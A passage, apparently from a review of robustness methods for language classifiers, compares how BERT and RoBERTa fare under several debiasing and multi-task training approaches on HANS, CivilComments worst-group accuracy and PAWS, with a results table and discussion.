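For word overlap, switching from BERT to RoBERTa helps more than any of the debiasing methods in Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison. For the association between demographic groups and toxicity, it makes things worse:

| Training | HANS, BERT | HANS, RoBERTa | CivilComments worst group, BERT | CivilComments worst group, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 74.5% | 59.0% | 55.7% |
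| Product of experts | 63.8% | 78.0% | 66.0% | 64.9% |
| SCER | 59.6% | 75.3% | 67.1% | 67.6% |
| All layers, balanced groups | 56.8% | 76.7% | 67.0% | 71.8% |
| Last layer, balanced groups | no gain | no gain | 71.8% | 72.1% |
| Erasure (LEACE) | 57.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 64.6% |

RoBERTa's better pre-training probably helps it learn from the few MNLI pairs that contradict the overlap rule. It doesn't correct a false association in the training data, such as the one between mentions of Christians and toxicity, and the pre-training text may contain the same association. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer brings both models to about 72%, so the choice of model hardly matters once the groups are balanced.

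Training on additional tasks is a third option. Tu and colleagues trained BERT-base on MNLI together with SNLI and two paraphrase datasets. In the results listed by He, accuracy on HANS rose from 62.5% to 68.2%, about as high as debiasing raises it, while accuracy on MNLI fell by 0.8 points. The same approach raised accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9% and slightly improved accuracy on QQP. However, the HANS experiment included PAWS among its training sets and the PAWS experiment included HANS, so each model was also trained on data from a related task that targets the overlap shortcut. For RoBERTa-base, the extra tasks helped on PAWS but lowered accuracy on HANS from 74.1% to 72.8%.
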